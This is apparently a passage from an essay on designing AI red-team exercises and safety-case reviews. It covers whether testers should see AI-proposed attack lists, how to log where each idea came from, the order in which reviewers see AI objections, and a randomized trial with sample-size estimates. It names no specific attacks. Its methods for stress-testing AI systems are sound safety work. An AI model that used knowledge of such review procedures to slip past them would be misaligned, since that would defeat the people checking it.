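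The manager then has to decide whether testers should see the attacks the machine has already run. George and Wiley's result suggests that a list of obvious ideas can make people more original if they are asked to avoid them, but the bicycle experiment suggests that even a banned example can narrow the range of ideas. A tool could avoid the choice by keeping the machine's list hidden and flagging a match only after a tester submits an attack. Testers would lose a minute or two on each duplicate but would never see the attacks they hadn't thought of.

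### Recording where each idea came from

A team can't improve any of these arrangements much unless it knows where its attacks came from. Four labels would probably be enough: the tester's own idea before seeing the list, the tester's own idea after seeing it, an AI suggestion the tester edited, and an AI suggestion sent unchanged. The manager can then see whether testers stop adding their own ideas once they have the list, and which kinds of failure only people find.

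Software should do as much of the labelling as possible, by logging which suggestions appeared on screen and when. The engineering faculty misjudged how an example had affected them, and testers who earn a bonus for original attacks have a reason to remember a suggested idea as their own. Logging costs little money, but testers may feel watched. If a manager uses the labels to rank people, testers will probably label their attacks less honestly.

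### Arranging a safety-case review

Safety-case reviewers can use the same order, with one more step. Each reviewer first reads a description of the system and privately writes down ways it could cause serious harm. They then read the developer's case, and finally the AI's objections. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended working out the routes to harm before reading anyone else's analysis. Putting the AI last extends their advice, and nobody has compared it with other orders.

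The early list will contain some mistakes and many threats that the case already addresses. Sorting these out takes time, but the reviewer can still use the threats already addressed to check the case.

Reviewers also influence each other. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people generate ideas in private, put them into an anonymous pool and then review them as a group, with separate phases for building on ideas and for criticising them. This suits a review team in which a junior member might hesitate to raise a far-fetched threat in front of a senior one. But because the ideas are anonymous, the group can't immediately ask the person with relevant expertise what they meant.

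An AI can meanwhile check the stated claims one by one, just as machines run listed attacks for a red team, which leaves people more time to search for missing threats. It may help to hide the AI's reasoning at first when reviewers assess its objections. De Freitas and colleagues warn that people who screen product ideas check less for themselves when an AI's recommendation comes with a rationale. A reviewer could read "the payment limit may not hold", look for the weakness alone, and then read the AI's reasoning. This is slower, and a reviewer may dismiss a good objection whose reason isn't obvious.

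In a team of six, keeping one reviewer from seeing the AI's objections throughout the review removes a sixth of the people who could check them, a much larger share than in a large red team. Doing so seems most worthwhile when the developer used the same model to help write the case, because the model's objections may then miss the same problems the case does.

### A trial inside an ordinary exercise

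A red team can find out whether its own list narrows the search by running a trial during normal work. The organiser randomly assigns testers to one of three conditions:

- They never see a list.
- They see the AI-proposed list at the start.
- They write and run their own ideas for the first 40 minutes, then see the list.

Everyone works for two hours, including any time spent reading the list. The AI proposes attacks but doesn't run them or judge the results, because otherwise the trial would mix the effect of seeing ideas with the effect of having a faster assistant. Testers in all three conditions receive the same briefing and the same sample report about an unrelated system, so that they write up attacks in similar detail. Testers without a list must not ask another chatbot for one.

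Before the exercise, people who haven't seen the AI's list plant 20 failures. The list has two versions, each pointing to a different ten, and the organiser gives each version to half of the teams that receive a list. The organiser also assigns a version to each team without a list, but never shows it to them, to determine which ten failures count as off-list for that team.

The organiser should put all the reports into a common format, because phrases borrowed from the AI could reveal which condition a report came from. Judges then check the reports without knowing the condition.

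The main result is how many different planted failures each team finds that are not on the list. If teams that start with the list find fewer of these than teams without a list, the list has narrowed the search. Comparing teams that start with the list to teams that write their own ideas before seeing it shows whether writing first reduces the loss. Comparing the teams that write first to the teams without a list shows how much of the loss remains. The listed planted failures and the real failures that teams find also matter, because they show what the list adds.

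The organiser should analyse the results by person as well as by team, but measuring collective coverage takes a much larger trial than measuring individual breadth. A team of four testers produces four individual scores but only one team score. If 12 testers are split into three teams, one for each condition, the trial produces only three team scores, and a difference between them could just mean that one team had an unusually good tester. The trial needs more teams, because making the existing ones larger would still leave only three scores.

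A standard approximation gives the number of teams for a comparison between two conditions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

teams per condition ≈ 16 ÷ (difference to detect ÷ standard deviation between teams)²

Suppose teams without a list find an average of six of the ten off-list planted failures, with a standard deviation of two. Detecting a drop to four would take about 16 teams per condition. With three conditions, that is 48 teams, or 192 testers in teams of four. Detecting a drop to five would take 64 teams per condition. If testers worked separately and were scored individually, 16 people per condition, or 48 in all, would be enough to detect a difference equally large relative to the spread of scores.

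If testers work alone, the organiser can get more from a small trial by drawing imaginary teams of four at random from a condition afterwards and pooling each team's findings. Repeating the draw a thousand times gives a good estimate of what such teams would cover, but the margin of error still has to reflect 16 people, because the same 16 make up all the teams. The method fails if testers talked to each other, because their searches are then no longer independent.

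If every team receives a version of the same AI-generated list, the trial tests only that list, which may be unusually good or bad. Generating a new list for each team that receives one makes the result apply more widely, but team scores will vary more, so the trial may need more teams.

Few companies have 192 red teamers, but a company with 12 can collect 16 team scores per condition over 16 exercises. Each time it tests a new version of its system, it can run one team of four in each of the three conditions and compare the teams within that exercise, so that differences between versions matter less. It should form new teams every time and account for the same people taking part repeatedly and gaining practice. Several companies could collect the scores sooner by agreeing on how to plant failures and pooling their results.
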